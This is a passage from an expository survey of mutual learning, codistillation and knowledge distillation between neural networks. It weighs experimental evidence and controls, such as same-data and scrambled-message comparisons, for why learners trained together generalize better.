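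In 2020, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li proposed an explanation now known as the multi-view account. It assumes that most images contain several features, each sufficient to identify the object. A heron, for example, has a dagger-shaped bill and a long curved neck. A network's random initial weights influence which feature it learns first. If it learns the bill first, it can classify most training photographs by the bill and memorize the few in which the bill is hidden. Once it classifies every training photograph correctly, there is little pressure to learn the neck, so it fails on new photographs that show only the neck.

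Another network with different initial weights may have learned the neck instead. This shows in its soft predictions for photographs that mix features. If an egret in the training set holds its neck like a heron, the second network might give "heron" a probability of 0.1, and the first can match that probability only by learning about necks. In Allen-Zhu and Li's mathematical model, a single network misclassifies about half of the images that show only one feature. A network that imitates one other network misclassifies about a quarter of them, while the average of many networks, or a single network trained to imitate that average, misclassifies almost none. Allen-Zhu and Li also looked for such redundant features in real networks by training new networks on separate groups of another network's internal channels.

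If this account is right, mutual learning can help even when both networks train on the same photographs, because each can pick up features from the other that it could have learned from the data itself. The second network is then a second search through the same data. An engineer could also train several networks one after another and have a final one imitate their average prediction, so the account does not by itself show that training networks simultaneously is worth the computation. It also does not guarantee that the shared features are good. If one bird classifier relies on bills and the other on water in the background, matching predictions may teach both classifiers to use bills and water.

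### Patterns that are easy to imitate

In *Learning from Teaching Regularization*, Jin, Che and colleagues (2024) use the partner differently, based on the hypothesis that patterns that generalize are easier for another learner to imitate than accidental ones. To imitate a network that has memorized labels, a learner has to pick up thousands of unrelated exceptions one by one, whereas it can learn a real regularity from a few cases and apply it to the rest.

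Their method trains a main network, the "teacher", together with a "student" that receives no labels and only tries to reproduce the teacher's predictions. The teacher minimizes

$$\text{error on labeled examples}+\alpha\cdot\text{divergence from the student's predictions}$$

so it pays a price for any pattern that the student fails to pick up. Only the teacher's performance counts in the end. The student may train on the teacher's own inputs, in which case the exchange adds no data.

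To test the hypothesis, Jin and colleagues trained one teacher on all the CIFAR-100 training images and another on a random 2,560 of them. The second overfitted, and its test accuracy was 14 points lower. Fresh students imitated the first teacher more closely and in fewer steps, as the hypothesis predicts. But the teachers also differed in how much data they were trained on, so the experiment can't show that spurious patterns are themselves harder to imitate.

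The method improved the main networks. In the comparisons below, Jin and colleagues gave the solo network as many training steps as the teacher and student combined. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

| Main network and task | Solo | With a student |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 accuracy | 81.14% | 82.89% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 accuracy, much smaller student | 84.09% | 85.38% |
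| LSTM (an older type of language model), perplexity | 82.75 | 71.72 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, accuracy on school mathematics problems | 39.81% | 41.87% |

The second row is the most informative because a student with 4 million weights improved a teacher with 26 million, so a stronger partner can't explain that gain. However, matching the total number of steps meant that the LLaMA-2 teacher went through its training data twice while the solo model went through it four times. Less repetition can reduce overfitting even without a student.

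Part of the gain also seems to come from imitation itself. When Jin and colleagues had a new network learn from an already trained network of the same design, with no feedback to the teacher, it achieved between a third and just over half of the full method's improvement on CIFAR-100. On the LSTM, results improved as the feedback strength α rose to 1 and then got worse, and four or five student steps for each teacher step worked best. Jin and colleagues suggest that with more steps, the student starts to copy the teacher's errors, so its success no longer distinguishes good patterns from bad.

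That points to a weakness in the hypothesis. "Bird standing in water" is a simple pattern, and a student would probably imitate it sooner than the shape of a bill. Memorized exceptions are harder to imitate, so training students to agree discourages them, but it may also favor a simple shortcut that holds throughout the training data and fails elsewhere.

### How different is the knowledge of two similar models?

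Methods that reward agreement also use up the differences that made a partner useful. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Corroborative Learning*, published in October 2026, try to avoid this. They begin with two models that have already trained separately on the same task. Each model keeps its original scores for the possible answers and learns a correction to them, using the labeled examples. The partner then serves as a check on the correction:

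1. Divide the training examples into groups and set one group aside.
2. On the remaining groups, fit a linear formula that predicts the first model's corrections from the second model's internal activity.
3. Test the formula on the group set aside, and repeat for every group.
4. Penalize the parts of the correction that the formula fails to predict, and do the same in the other direction.

A correction that reflects a chance feature of a few examples should be hard to predict from another model's activity. The models never have to give the same answers, and each works alone after training.

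Zhang and colleagues motivate the method with two models that extract relations between named things in a text. The models' scores differed by only 0.211 points on a 100-point scale. Yet only the first model was right on 636 test examples, and only the second was right on another 618. An "oracle" that used the true labels to select the correct model's answer whenever the two differed in correctness would have beaten the better model by 7.254 points.

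That figure may include luck as well as knowledge the models could give each other. If two people guess at 100 true-or-false questions, each gets about 50 right, including about 25 that the other gets wrong. An oracle that picks the right answer whenever either person has it scores about 75, a gain of 25 points from two people who know nothing. Some of the models in the study differ only in their random seed, and part of their disagreement may be equally accidental. The comparison shows that models with nearly equal scores can make very different mistakes, and it gives an upper limit on what choosing between existing answers could achieve, but it does not measure how much of the difference is knowledge that a partner could learn.

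The actual gains were much smaller. Across six language tasks, models trained with a partner beat models that learned corrections alone by an average of 0.52 points. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the pairing, so that the partner's activity came from the wrong examples, the gain shrank to 0.03 points, so the correct pairing matters. But one task, Re-TACRED, accounts for more than 60% of the average gain. On that task, learning corrections alone made the models 1.75 points worse than they had been at the start, and training with a partner mostly prevented that loss. On the other five tasks, the gain was between 0.21 and 0.28 points.

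Differences in training time further complicate the result. Corroborative Learning took 2.23 times as long as solo training, while deep mutual learning took 1.20 times as long. With training time matched, Corroborative Learning's average lead over deep mutual learning was 0.035 points, with a reported uncertainty of 0.028.

The checks by Zhang and colleagues support their account of the mechanism. Shrinking a correction removes both noise and useful signal, so their theory predicts a benefit only when the noise is large enough. If the penalty halves a correction, for example, the noise variance must exceed a third of the squared signal. The measured error fell from 0.182 to 0.154 in directions of change that met the condition and rose from 0.045 to 0.059 in the others. Regularization should have this effect, so the robustness explanation is plausible here. The results don't rule out information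 sharing, because models of different designs may also bring knowledge from different earlier training.

### When agreement counts as evidence

All these methods treat agreement as a sign that a pattern is real, but that sign is weaker when the learners tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two classifiers answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 80% of the time, whatever the true answer. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of cases and are right in 94% of those. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they agree on 84% of cases but are right in only 86% of those. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every case and are right 80% of the time, so the second classifier adds no information.

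The philosopher William Wimsatt discussed this problem in 1981. He called a result robust if several independent methods lead to it, which is a different sense from better generalization. He warned of false robustness, where the methods look independent but share an assumption that produces the result. In one of his examples, from evolutionary biology, many mathematical models agreed that group selection, the spread of traits through the success of whole groups, could rarely matter. The biologist Michael Wade found that the models shared simplifying assumptions that worked against group selection, such as that migrants from all groups mix in one pool before they found new groups, so their agreement added little support for that conclusion.

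A disagreement penalty can't correct a mistake that the learners share. If two bird classifiers have both learned to identify waterbirds by the water in the background, they will agree about a heron in a stubble field and both be wrong. More unlabeled photographs from the same ponds won't expose the mistake either.

Squared error makes the limit precise. A predictor's expected error consists of unavoidable noise, the squared bias (the systematic part of its error) and the variance (the part that depends on which sample it happened to get). For two predictors that train in the same way on independent samples,

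$$E\big[(f_1-f_2)^2\big]=2\times\text{variance}$$

and the bias cancels out. Agreement between them is evidence that the accidents of the sample no longer matter, but it reveals nothing about errors they have in common. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, prove that several standard training methods can bring disagreement of this kind close to zero without any coordination, for instance by combining more models or searching over larger networks. Near-perfect agreement can therefore come from the training method alone.

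Exchange weakens the evidence further. Two classifiers rewarded for matching on a photograph will tend to match on it whether they are right or wrong, so their agreement before the exchange was stronger confirmation. Separate views are a partial exception. If page words and link words are independent among pages with the same label, the two classifiers' errors on new pages remain independent in that sense even after co-training, because each classifier still sees only its own view. Wang and Zhou recount an earlier proof that in such a case the disagreement rate limits the error rate. Real views are rarely that independent, and Blum and Mitchell thought their own theorem showed how implausible the assumption was for web pages.

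### Keeping the learners different

One way to address shared errors is to keep the learners from becoming too similar. Brazowski and Schneidman (2020), in *Collective Learning by Ensembles of Altruistic Diversifying Neural Networks*, reversed the penalty on disagreement, so that small image classifiers were rewarded for disagreeing. The average of two such networks was 1.7% more accurate than the average of two independent ones, and with 50 networks the advantage was 7.3%. But each network alone became worse as the push toward disagreement grew, so this method does not make an individual learner generalize better.

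Zhang and colleagues tested two milder methods from 2025 that preserve some difference between partners, and the results were mixed. On CrossRE, a relation-extraction task, plain deep mutual learning raised the average score by 1.40 points over the starting models, while the difference-preserving methods raised it by 1.04 and 0.68. On ImageNet photographs with all labels available, both outperformed deep mutual learning, by 0.03 and 0.09 points. Jin and colleagues also found a small advantage for partners of different designs. A large vision model reached 85.92% on ImageNet with a smaller model as its student and 85.65% with one of its own design.

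Agreement can help correct an error only if the learners differ in whatever causes it. Two networks with different random weights may memorize different exceptions, so agreement can help remove those. Two networks of different designs may also rely on different shortcuts. But if every heron in their training data stands in water, neither difference provides evidence against using water to identify herons.

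## Does the gain remain when both learners see the same data?

The same-data control tests whether two networks can still learn something useful from each other when they differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples.

The expected gain depends on where a network's errors come from. Suppose we train two networks separately and average their predictions. Under squared error, the part of a network's error that varies between training runs is the sum of two variances. The sample variance v_s comes from which examples the network got, and the training variance v_r comes from random choices such as the starting weights.

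| Prediction | Variance |
|---|---|
| One network | v_s + v_r |
| Average of two networks with separate samples | v_s/2 + v_r/2 |
| Average of two networks with the same sample | v_s + v_r/2 |

Networks trained on the same sample share the errors that come from it, so averaging the networks does not reduce v_s. Training on identical data therefore gives only v_r/(v_s + v_r) of the gain from separate samples. If v_s is three times v_r, for example, the gain is a quarter as large. For least squares v_r is zero, which is why averaging did nothing in the earlier regression with shared examples.

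But averaging requires no exchange during training. If training the networks to agree also makes each one less sensitive to its own sample, v_s falls and the gain can be larger. A same-data control is therefore more informative if the study also reports the average of two networks trained separately.

### How codistillation works

Anil and colleagues codistill copies of one model design as follows:

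1. Give every copy its own random starting weights.
2. For a fixed number of steps, train each copy on the labels alone.
3. From then on, for each batch of examples, compute a copy's predictions and also the predictions that the other copies would make for the same batch.
4. Adjust the copy's weights to reduce two penalties, one for missing the labels and one for differing from the average of the other copies' predictions.
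5. Continue until the copies stop improving.

With N copies, the update for copy i on an example x with label y is

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\Big[\phi\big(y,F(\theta_i,x)\big)+\psi\Big(\tfrac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}F(\theta_j,x),\;F(\theta_i,x)\Big)\Big]$$

where θᵢ stands for the copy's weights, F for its prediction, η for the step size, φ for the penalty on missing the label and ψ for the penalty on disagreement. Step 2 delays the exchange because a beginner's predictions are of little use, and because copies that imitate each other too early lose their differences.

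The copies can learn from each other's older predictions. In the main experiments by Anil and colleagues, each copy periodically loaded a saved version of its partner's weights and used it to compute the partner's predictions. Loading a new version every 50 steps worked well, and longer intervals slowed learning slightly. A copy never receives its partner's examples, only the partner's predictions for the copy's own examples, so anything it learns about the partner's data must first have changed the partner's weights.

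In most of their experiments, Sodhani and colleagues had the copies send each other predictions instead of weights. This takes far less communication, but both copies must process the same batch at the same time. These experiments therefore control for differences in data at every step.

### One pass through a large body of text

Anil and colleagues tested codistillation on 673 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English web text. They first measured how many graphics processors (GPUs) were useful for training a single language model. Each GPU processed a fixed amount of text per step, so doubling the GPUs doubled the text used for each update. Adding GPUs reduced the number of steps the model needed, up to 128 GPUs. Going from 128 to 256 did not reduce it further, even though they tuned the step size separately for each number of GPUs.

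They then used the extra 128 GPUs to train a second copy of the model. With codistillation, a model reached the solo 128-GPU model's lowest error in half as many steps, and its error then fell further.

Anil and colleagues also compared codistillation with two forms of label smoothing. One replaced the partner's predictions with equal probabilities for all tokens, and the other replaced them with each token's overall frequency in the text. Neither accounted for the gain, so it did not come merely from discouraging overconfident predictions. They also compared codistillation with an ensemble that averaged the predictions of two separately trained 128-GPU models. The codistilled model learned almost as fast as this ensemble, so a single model gained most of the benefit of averaging two.

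All of these runs gave the two groups of GPUs different text. When Anil and colleagues gave both groups identical text, the codistilled model did only slightly better than the solo model, whereas different text produced a much larger gain. They concluded that the copies had passed each other useful information about the text each had read. They do not give a figure for the slight gain, so the result supports ranking the two causes but not calculating how much each contributed.

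The amount of text processed supports their conclusion. Two groups that each train for half as many steps as a solo model process the same total amount of text. When the codistilled model matched the solo model's best error, the pair had therefore saved time without reducing the total text processed. Text processed by the partner had helped the model about as much as text it processed itself.

The extra text would not necessarily have produced the same gain without a partner. The single 256-GPU model received as much text per step as the pair, yet needed as many steps as the 128-GPU model. A likely reason is that a larger batch only makes each update less noisy, and beyond a certain size noise no longer holds the model back. A partner's weights, by contrast, contain the results of thousands of separate updates. The results therefore show that the exchange was an effective way to use more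 text at once, but not that the text alone explains the gain.

Anil and colleagues also trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. A codistilled network reached 75% accuracy after 5,250 steps, compared with 7,250 for a solo network, and ended at 75.6%. In that experiment, they did not compare learners that saw the same data with learners that saw different data. Sodhani and colleagues add that the batches were large enough to lower the accuracy a solo network could reach, which weakened the baseline.

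### Many passes through one dataset

Even the pair processed only 2.3% of the web text. Most models other than the largest language models train on the same examples many times, and Sodhani and colleagues studied that case. They trained two ResNet-50 networks (a common image classifier) on ImageNet with batches of 256 photographs, and a solo network with batches of 512. Both setups used the same total number of GPUs and ran for the same number of steps.

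With ordinary settings, the codistilled networks did worse than the solo network on both the training photographs and new ones, which is a sign of too much regularization. Their weights also stayed closer to their starting values. When Sodhani and colleagues lowered the weight decay in stages to zero, the codistilled networks reached 75.8%, compared with 76.1% for the solo network. In machine translation, the researchers had to reduce or remove label smoothing before codistillation performed well.

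Codistillation had evidently replaced some of the effect of the other regularization. This is good evidence that interaction can change a learner's inductive bias without new data. But on the full ImageNet collection, the pair only matched a single network given equal computation, so the new bias was no better than the one already provided by weight decay, which takes little computation.

Codistillation had a larger advantage when data was scarce. Sodhani and colleagues trained networks on fractions of ImageNet, making proportionally more passes over smaller fractions to keep the number of updates the same. All the networks overfitted more as the fraction shrank, but the codistilled ones overfitted less than the solo ones, and their lead grew. Translation showed the same pattern. With 4.56 million English–German sentence pairs, codistillation and solo training gave similar errors on new sentences.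 With 153,000 German–English pairs, the loss on new sentences was 2.31 for codistillation and 2.37 for solo training.

Both learners had identical examples, so new information can't explain a lead that grows as data shrinks. Part of the lead might come from less repetition. If the batch sizes were the same as in the main experiment, each codistilled network went through its examples half as often as the solo network, and that alone would reduce overfitting. Training a solo network with the smaller batch for the same number of steps would show whether this accounts for part of the lead.

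Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2017) found larger same-data gains in *Deep Mutual Learning*, the original paper on the method. They trained six pairings of image classifiers for 200 passes over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100. Every network was 0.27 to 3.74 percentage points more accurate than the same network trained alone. Even two large networks improved, from 78.69% each to 80.28% and 80.08%. However, the solo networks were trained without the extra computation that each pair used on its second network.

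Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to the probabilities that a partner gives to wrong answers. Matching these makes a network less confident, which they argue leads it to a flatter minimum, a setting of the weights where small changes barely affect the error. Networks at flatter minima often generalize better. But *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that codistillation by itself did not change how confident the networks were, so lower confidence is a doubtful general explanation.

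Experiments by Kim and colleagues on scarce text suggest that the benefit depends on repeating the data rather than on whether the data are images or text. They trained language models on only 200 million tokens, with up to 16 passes in their tuned recipe, and averaged models that differed only in their random choices. They estimated that a single model of unlimited size would reach a loss of 3.43, while the average of many models with 300 million weights each would reach 3.34. Averaging just three such models gave a loss below 3.43. Varying only the starting weights, or only the order of the text, gave most of the benefit.

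These models exchanged nothing, but Kim and colleagues also trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best solo model of that size. A learner can therefore improve by learning from the predictions of others that had no additional data, even without training alongside them.

Kim and colleagues found that the best weight decay for the largest models was about 30 times the usual value. When a codistilled pair beats a solo model with default settings, the gain may therefore come only from regularization that better tuning would have given the solo model. However, Kim and colleagues' ensembles also outperformed well-regularized solo models.

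### Different features in the same images

Sodhani and colleagues also asked when additional partners help. They were guided by the multi-view account, which holds that networks trained on the same data learn different useful features. They took a network already trained on CIFAR-10 and kept its first main block of layers, which turns each image into 160 channels of features. They divided these channels into eight groups of 20 and gave each new network one group. They then trained each new network's remaining layers from scratch, alone or with partners.

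In one version, each network had a different group and the first block stayed frozen. Performance improved with each increase from one network to two, four and eight. In another version, the first block could change during training, and going from four networks to eight added almost nothing. Sodhani and colleagues infer that the networks must have different features throughout training, not just at the start.

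The frozen version gave every network the same images, but each partner's predictions drew on channels that the others did not receive, so the gain includes information sharing. A cleaner version started the first block from random weights and gave every network the same group of channels. With these identical inputs, accuracy still rose with up to four networks, but it fell with eight.

Results on full datasets vary in the same way. Four codistilled ResNet-50 networks did no better on ImageNet than two. On the small German–English dataset, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 33.12 for one model to 33.20 for two, 33.53 for four and 33.94 for eight. But each added model used additional processors, so total computation also grew.

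A further experiment on ImageNet shows how easily the benefit of a stronger partner can be mistaken for the benefit of training more networks together. ResNet-50 improved when it trained with both ResNet-18, which is smaller, and ResNeXt-101, which is larger, but it improved more when Sodhani and colleagues removed ResNet-18. They attributed the gain to the larger partner and suspected that the smaller one had over-regularized the others. ResNeXt-101 also differs from ResNet-50 in design, so separating the effect of strength from that of variety would require a partner of equal size and different design.

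### Changing how much data the learners share

A researcher can also vary how much the two learners' data overlap. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, did this for small networks that classify molecules and materials, for example by whether a compound is toxic. They were mainly interested in stability, which they measured by churn, the share of test cases whose predicted class changes when the same kind of model trains on a different sample. Across nine datasets, two such models differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 points on average but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test cases.

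To reduce churn, Prastalo and Jablonka trained two networks with a penalty on disagreement and averaged their predictions. Each network had its own bootstrap sample, which is as large as the original dataset but drawn with replacement, so some examples repeat and others are missing. Each sample contains about 63% of the distinct examples, and two independent samples share about 40% of the dataset. Prastalo and Jablonka compared this setup with giving the networks non-overlapping portions of the data and with giving both the same bootstrap sample. Churn below is relative to a single network, averaged over 11 datasets.

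| Data in common | Change in churn, percentage points | Datasets where accuracy fell by more than 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | −10.1 | 2 |
| About 40% | −7.7 | 1 |
| All | −5.3 | 1 |

About half of the stability gain remained when the networks had identical data. Averaging explains little of that half. On the eight datasets with both figures, training five networks on the same sample without exchange and then averaging their predictions reduced churn by a mean of 0.8 points, while training two networks on identical data with a penalty on disagreement reduced it by 5.4. In terms of the earlier variance formula, the penalty appears to have made the networks less sensitive to the sample itself. Ordinary weight decay had no detectable effect on churn at any strength tested, so codistillation was not simply a substitute for it here.

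However, Prastalo and Jablonka point out that a model can be consistently wrong, and a network that ignored its input would have no churn at all. Too strong a penalty can push networks toward ignoring their input. In a test with a different network design and partly overlapping data, the original penalty cut churn from 23.0% to 7.1% but lowered accuracy from 74.2% to 58.2%. A penalty one-thirtieth as strong cut churn to 11.1%, with accuracy at 74.7%. On the dataset about the heat resistance of porous materials, accuracy fell by more than 5 points at all three levels of overlap.

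The trend across overlaps has two further weaknesses. Prastalo and Jablonka chose the strength of the penalty for the 40% version, and the best strength may differ for the others. The total amount of data also changes with the overlap. Two networks with the same bootstrap sample see about 63% of the distinct examples between them, two with independent samples see about 86%, and two separate portions can cover the whole dataset. Information sharing would predict the larger effect at low overlap, but the effect could also arise because successive pairs then train on more similar data overall. Because the study tests the averaged prediction, it does not measure how much either network improved alone.

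Anil and colleagues tested a single member of a codistilled pair on ad-click data. Its predictions differed by an average of 0.019 between two training runs, compared with 0.029 for a solo network and 0.022 for an ensemble of two. Its error was also slightly lower than the solo network's. So an individual learner can gain at least some of the stability.

### A group that searches for one rule

Simple programs, called agents, that learn a logical rule together are the clearest case of a group outperforming one learner with the same examples. *SMILE* (2007) introduced the method, and in 2010 Bourgne and colleagues investigated why the group did better.

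A rule in this system is a list of conditions, such as "bit 1 is on and bit 4 is off", and it gives the answer yes if any condition holds. All agents share one current rule, but each remembers its own examples. When an agent receives an example that contradicts the rule, the group proceeds as follows:

1. The agent revises the rule as little as possible, so that it fits all the examples in the agent's memory.
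2. It sends the revised rule to another agent, which acts as a critic.
3. The critic accepts the rule or returns a counterexample from its own memory.
4. After a counterexample, the agent revises the rule again and the checking restarts.
5. Once every critic has accepted the rule, the whole group adopts it.

The final rule fits every example the group received. In the pooled-data control, a solo agent with the same revision method receives all of those examples and also ends with a rule that fits them.

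Bourgne and colleagues used two artificial tasks. In the 11-bit multiplexer, three bits give an address from 0 to 7, and the answer is the value of the data bit at that address. In the harder XOR task, the answer is yes if an odd number of three particular bits are on, and the other 25 bits are irrelevant. The learners received 200 examples of the multiplexer and 100 of the XOR task.

They also built two variants of the method to separate possible causes. In SmileV, one agent learns from all the examples except the last. A second agent starts with an empty rule and the last example, and the first agent corrects that rule with counterexamples. This tests the effect of selection, since the second agent learns only from examples that expose a mistake. On the multiplexer, it needed about 70 such examples. In SmileO, there are as many agents as examples, and each agent in turn receives one example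 and revises the rule left by the agent before it. Because agents remember few examples, critics reject many of their proposals, and the group tries many more rules. SmileO therefore adds a wider search to the effect of selection.

| Method | Accuracy, multiplexer | Accuracy, XOR task |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.874 | 0.63 |
| Selected counterexamples (SmileV) | 0.902 | 0.76 |
| Selection and wider search (SmileO) | 0.948 | 0.919 |
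| Full group, examples distributed at random | 0.950 | 0.952 |

On the multiplexer, selection accounts for about 37% of the total gain and the wider search for about 61%. On the XOR task the shares are about 40% and 49%, and the rest comes either from distributing the examples at random or from chance. Bourgne and colleagues chose the numbers of examples at which the group's lead was greatest, so these gains are the largest the method produced.

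When the agents revise their rules, they delete any condition that a more general one already covers, which favors short rules. A wider search helps because trying more rules makes the agents more likely to find a short one that fits every example. If the true rule is also short, such a rule is probably close to it. The interaction therefore strengthened a useful preference for simplicity, which is a better inductive bias in the sense of the robustness explanation.

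On real datasets the group rarely did better than one agent, and Bourgne and colleagues attribute this to noise. The method requires a rule that fits every example, including any with wrong labels. Searching more widely for a rule that fits those errors does not bring the learner closer to the correct rule.

Later experiments support the importance of search. In *Apprentissage Multi Agent à Mémoire Bornée*, Bourgne, Soldano and El Fallah Seghrouchni (2012) limited how many examples each agent could remember. Ten agents with unlimited memory scored 80.5% on the XOR task. With room for only 20 examples each, they scored 97.1% under the best of the settings tested. The group could still store all 100 examples between its members, but individual agents made more mistakes and so tried more rules. Forgetting can't have added information, and the limited agents took less time than the unlimited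 ones (3.2 seconds versus 4.3). For a single agent, a tighter memory limit lowered accuracy on the tasks tested. On a dataset of chess endgames, no memory limit raised the group's accuracy above its unlimited level of 97.5%.

*Collaborative Concept Learning* (Bourgne, Bouthinon and colleagues, 2009) describes a version in which agents exchanged examples but kept their own rules. This version learned less well than the one with a shared rule. The group recovered some of the advantage when its members combined their answers on new cases, which is again the benefit of an ensemble.

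These experiments did not compare the group with a solo agent given the same amount of compute, although the group's running time grew in proportion to the number of agents. A solo agent could have used that time to process the examples in many different orders and keep the shortest rule that fit them.

### Why the results differ

The number of passes over the data explains much of why the same-data gain is small on web text and larger elsewhere. In a single pass, each example appears only once, so memorizing it has no benefit. Learners therefore overfit little, and a partner can't help much by preventing overfitting, though one trained on different text can still add a lot of information. After many passes, a learner has extracted most of the useful information from its examples and begins to fit their noise, so regularization becomes more valuable.

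Repetition can also make a partner useless, because once a network has memorized its training labels, its predictions on those examples only repeat them. Anil and colleagues showed this with an experiment from the work on deep mutual learning, in which a large, already trained network taught ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100. With a version of the teacher that had nearly perfect accuracy on its training images, the student reached 69.5%. With a different saved version, it reached 70.7%, the same as the reported result for networks that learn together. In this experiment, the advantage of training together came from having a partner that had not yet memorized the labels, and a well-chosen, already trained teacher gave the same advantage.

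The amount of data matters separately from the number of passes. In the experiments on fractions of ImageNet, the benefit of codistillation grew as the number of photographs fell, with the number of updates held constant. For the museum's classifiers, which would go through 5,000 photographs many times, those results are a better guide than the slight gain on web text.

Finally, the learners have to stay different, whereas codistillation makes them more alike. Kim and colleagues found that large ensembles worked best when each member had less weight decay and more passes over the data than would suit a single model. These settings lowered the estimated limit of the ensemble's loss from 3.34 to 3.27. Each member overfits more, but Kim and colleagues suggest that this may help the members learn different features.

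Too much variation can also hurt when learners build on a common result. In the 2010 experiments, Bourgne and colleagues had agents forget the counterexamples they received after each revision, which made successive rules vary more. This helped groups of 10. In groups of 200 that consulted one critic at a time, the rules varied so much that accuracy fell, though it remained above that of a single agent. Collecting counterexamples from all critics at once made revisions steadier and restored the gain.

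## Does the content of the exchanged messages matter?

A same-data control removes the partner's extra data, while a scrambled-message control changes only the messages. The learners still exchange messages at every step, but the researcher alters each message so that it loses part of its connection to the example. If a learner improves as much as it did with unaltered messages, its improvement did not depend on the lost part of that connection.

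Suppose a partner's prediction for a photograph is "heron 0.70, egret 0.25, crane 0.04, pigeon 0.01". A researcher could replace it in several ways.

| What the learner receives instead | What this removes | What it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| The same probability for every species (a uniform target) | Everything about the photograph and about the species | Pressure against overconfident predictions |
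| The partner's prediction for a different photograph | The link between message and photograph | The general mix of predictions |
| Only the 0.70, used to decide how much this photograph counts in training | All probabilities for wrong answers | Which photographs the partner finds hard |
| The same weights, shuffled among photographs | Which photographs the partner finds hard | Unequal weights |
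| "Heron 0.70, pigeon 0.25, egret 0.01, crane 0.04" | Which species resemble a heron | The top answer, and how much probability the wrong answers share |

The second of these can do harm as well as remove a benefit, because a heron may now be paired with a confident prediction of "duck". The tests of Corroborative Learning used shuffled pairing as a control of this kind.

### Permuting the wrong answers

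The permutation control comes from *Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018). They trained a teacher network on the labels of CIFAR-100, then trained a student network of the same design to match the teacher's predictions on the same photographs. The student usually beat its teacher, despite having no extra data or capacity.

A teacher's predictions might help a student in two ways. The probabilities for wrong answers might show the student which categories look alike, or the predictions might only change how much each photograph counts in training. The second effect appears in the training signal for the correct category, which is the student's probability q minus the target. An ordinary label makes this q − 1, while a teacher with confidence p makes it q − p, so the student learns less from photographs that the teacher is unsure about.

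To test the second idea, Furlanello and colleagues trained students on ordinary labels and weighted each photograph s in a batch by the teacher's highest probability for it:

$$w_s=\frac{\max_k p_s(k)}{\sum_u \max_k p_u(k)}$$

To test the first explanation, the researchers kept the teacher's top answer and its probability but shuffled the remaining probabilities among the other answers. The table gives error rates on new photographs.

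| Weights in the network | Labels only (the teacher) | Full predictions | Permuted predictions | Confidence weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 million | 18.25% | 16.95% | 17.84% | 17.84% |
| 16.1 million | 17.69% | 16.69% | 17.43% | 17.42% |
| 22.4 million | 17.16% | 16.36% | 16.84% | 17.16% |
| 50.4 million | 16.87% | 16.00% | 16.34% | 17.12% |

On average, full predictions lowered the error by 0.99 points, permuted predictions by 0.38 and confidence weights by 0.11. Permuting the predictions therefore preserved a little over a third of the gain, and the rest depended on which wrong answers received the probability. Confidence weights explain little of the gain, since they lowered the error of two networks, left one unchanged and raised the error of the largest, although the paper's text reports three improvements. A second run with full predictions, from a different random start, gave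 the smallest network an error of 17.61% instead of 16.95%, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

In *Introspective Learning by Distilling Knowledge from Online Self-explanation*, Gu, Wu and Tresp (2020) repeated these controls on CIFAR-10 with five runs per setting and a teacher larger than its students. One student scored 86.86% with labels alone, 88.48% with full predictions and 87.73% with permuted ones. A smaller student scored 85.18%, 86.55% and 86.30% in the same settings. Permuted predictions therefore produced 54% of the gain from full predictions for the first student and 82% for the smaller one.

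They also moved the confidence weights to the wrong photographs. The correct weights gave 87.03% and 85.65%, and the shuffled weights gave 87.41% and 85.74%. Shuffling did no damage, so the gain can't have come from the teacher's judgment about which photographs are hard. Gu and colleagues concluded that distillation works partly by conveying which categories are similar and partly by putting some probability on wrong answers, which keeps the student from becoming overconfident.

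### Replacing the teacher with a constant

If preventing overconfidence is enough to produce the gains, a student doesn't need a teacher. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) tested this in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* by replacing the teacher's signal with uniform targets, which they show to be equivalent to label smoothing. Teacher and student had the same design and starting weights. Each accuracy below is the average of ten runs at the best of three strengths for the teacher's signal or the uniform targets.

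| Task | Trained independently | Real teacher | Uniform targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95.2% | 95.4% | 95.7% |
| Photographs (TinyImageNet, with altered copies) | 64.0% | 64.4% | 65.7% |
| Spoken words (SpeechCommands) | 87.0% | 88.7% | 89.2% |
| City sounds (UrbanSound8K) | 79.5% | 79.6% | 80.8% |

Uniform targets gave the best accuracy on all four tasks, but testing only one weight for the targets could have hidden this. On TinyImageNet, when the target made up 90% of the training signal, students scored 64.2% with the teacher and 40.0% with uniform targets. At 50%, they scored 64.4% with the teacher and 65.7% with uniform targets. A scrambled or empty message therefore needs as much tuning as the real one, or the real one will look better than it is.

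The teacher did influence its students. An independently trained network gave a different answer from the TinyImageNet teacher on 19.6% of new photographs, while the most strongly taught students did so on 13.6%. But compared with the best control, agreement rose by about 12 points on photographs the teacher got wrong and by far less on those it got right. This is expected because the labels already push every student toward the right answers, so the teacher's added influence is mostly where it departs from the labels. Evidence that students copy their partner therefore doesn't establish why they score better.

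The effect on agreement also depended on the teacher. When Mason-Williams and colleagues trained the teacher without altered copies of the photographs, it memorized 99.98% of its training labels, and its students disagreed with it almost as often as independent networks did (15.1% versus 15.3%). This teacher's predictions on the training images added almost nothing to the labels, as with the memorizing teacher that Anil and colleagues tested.

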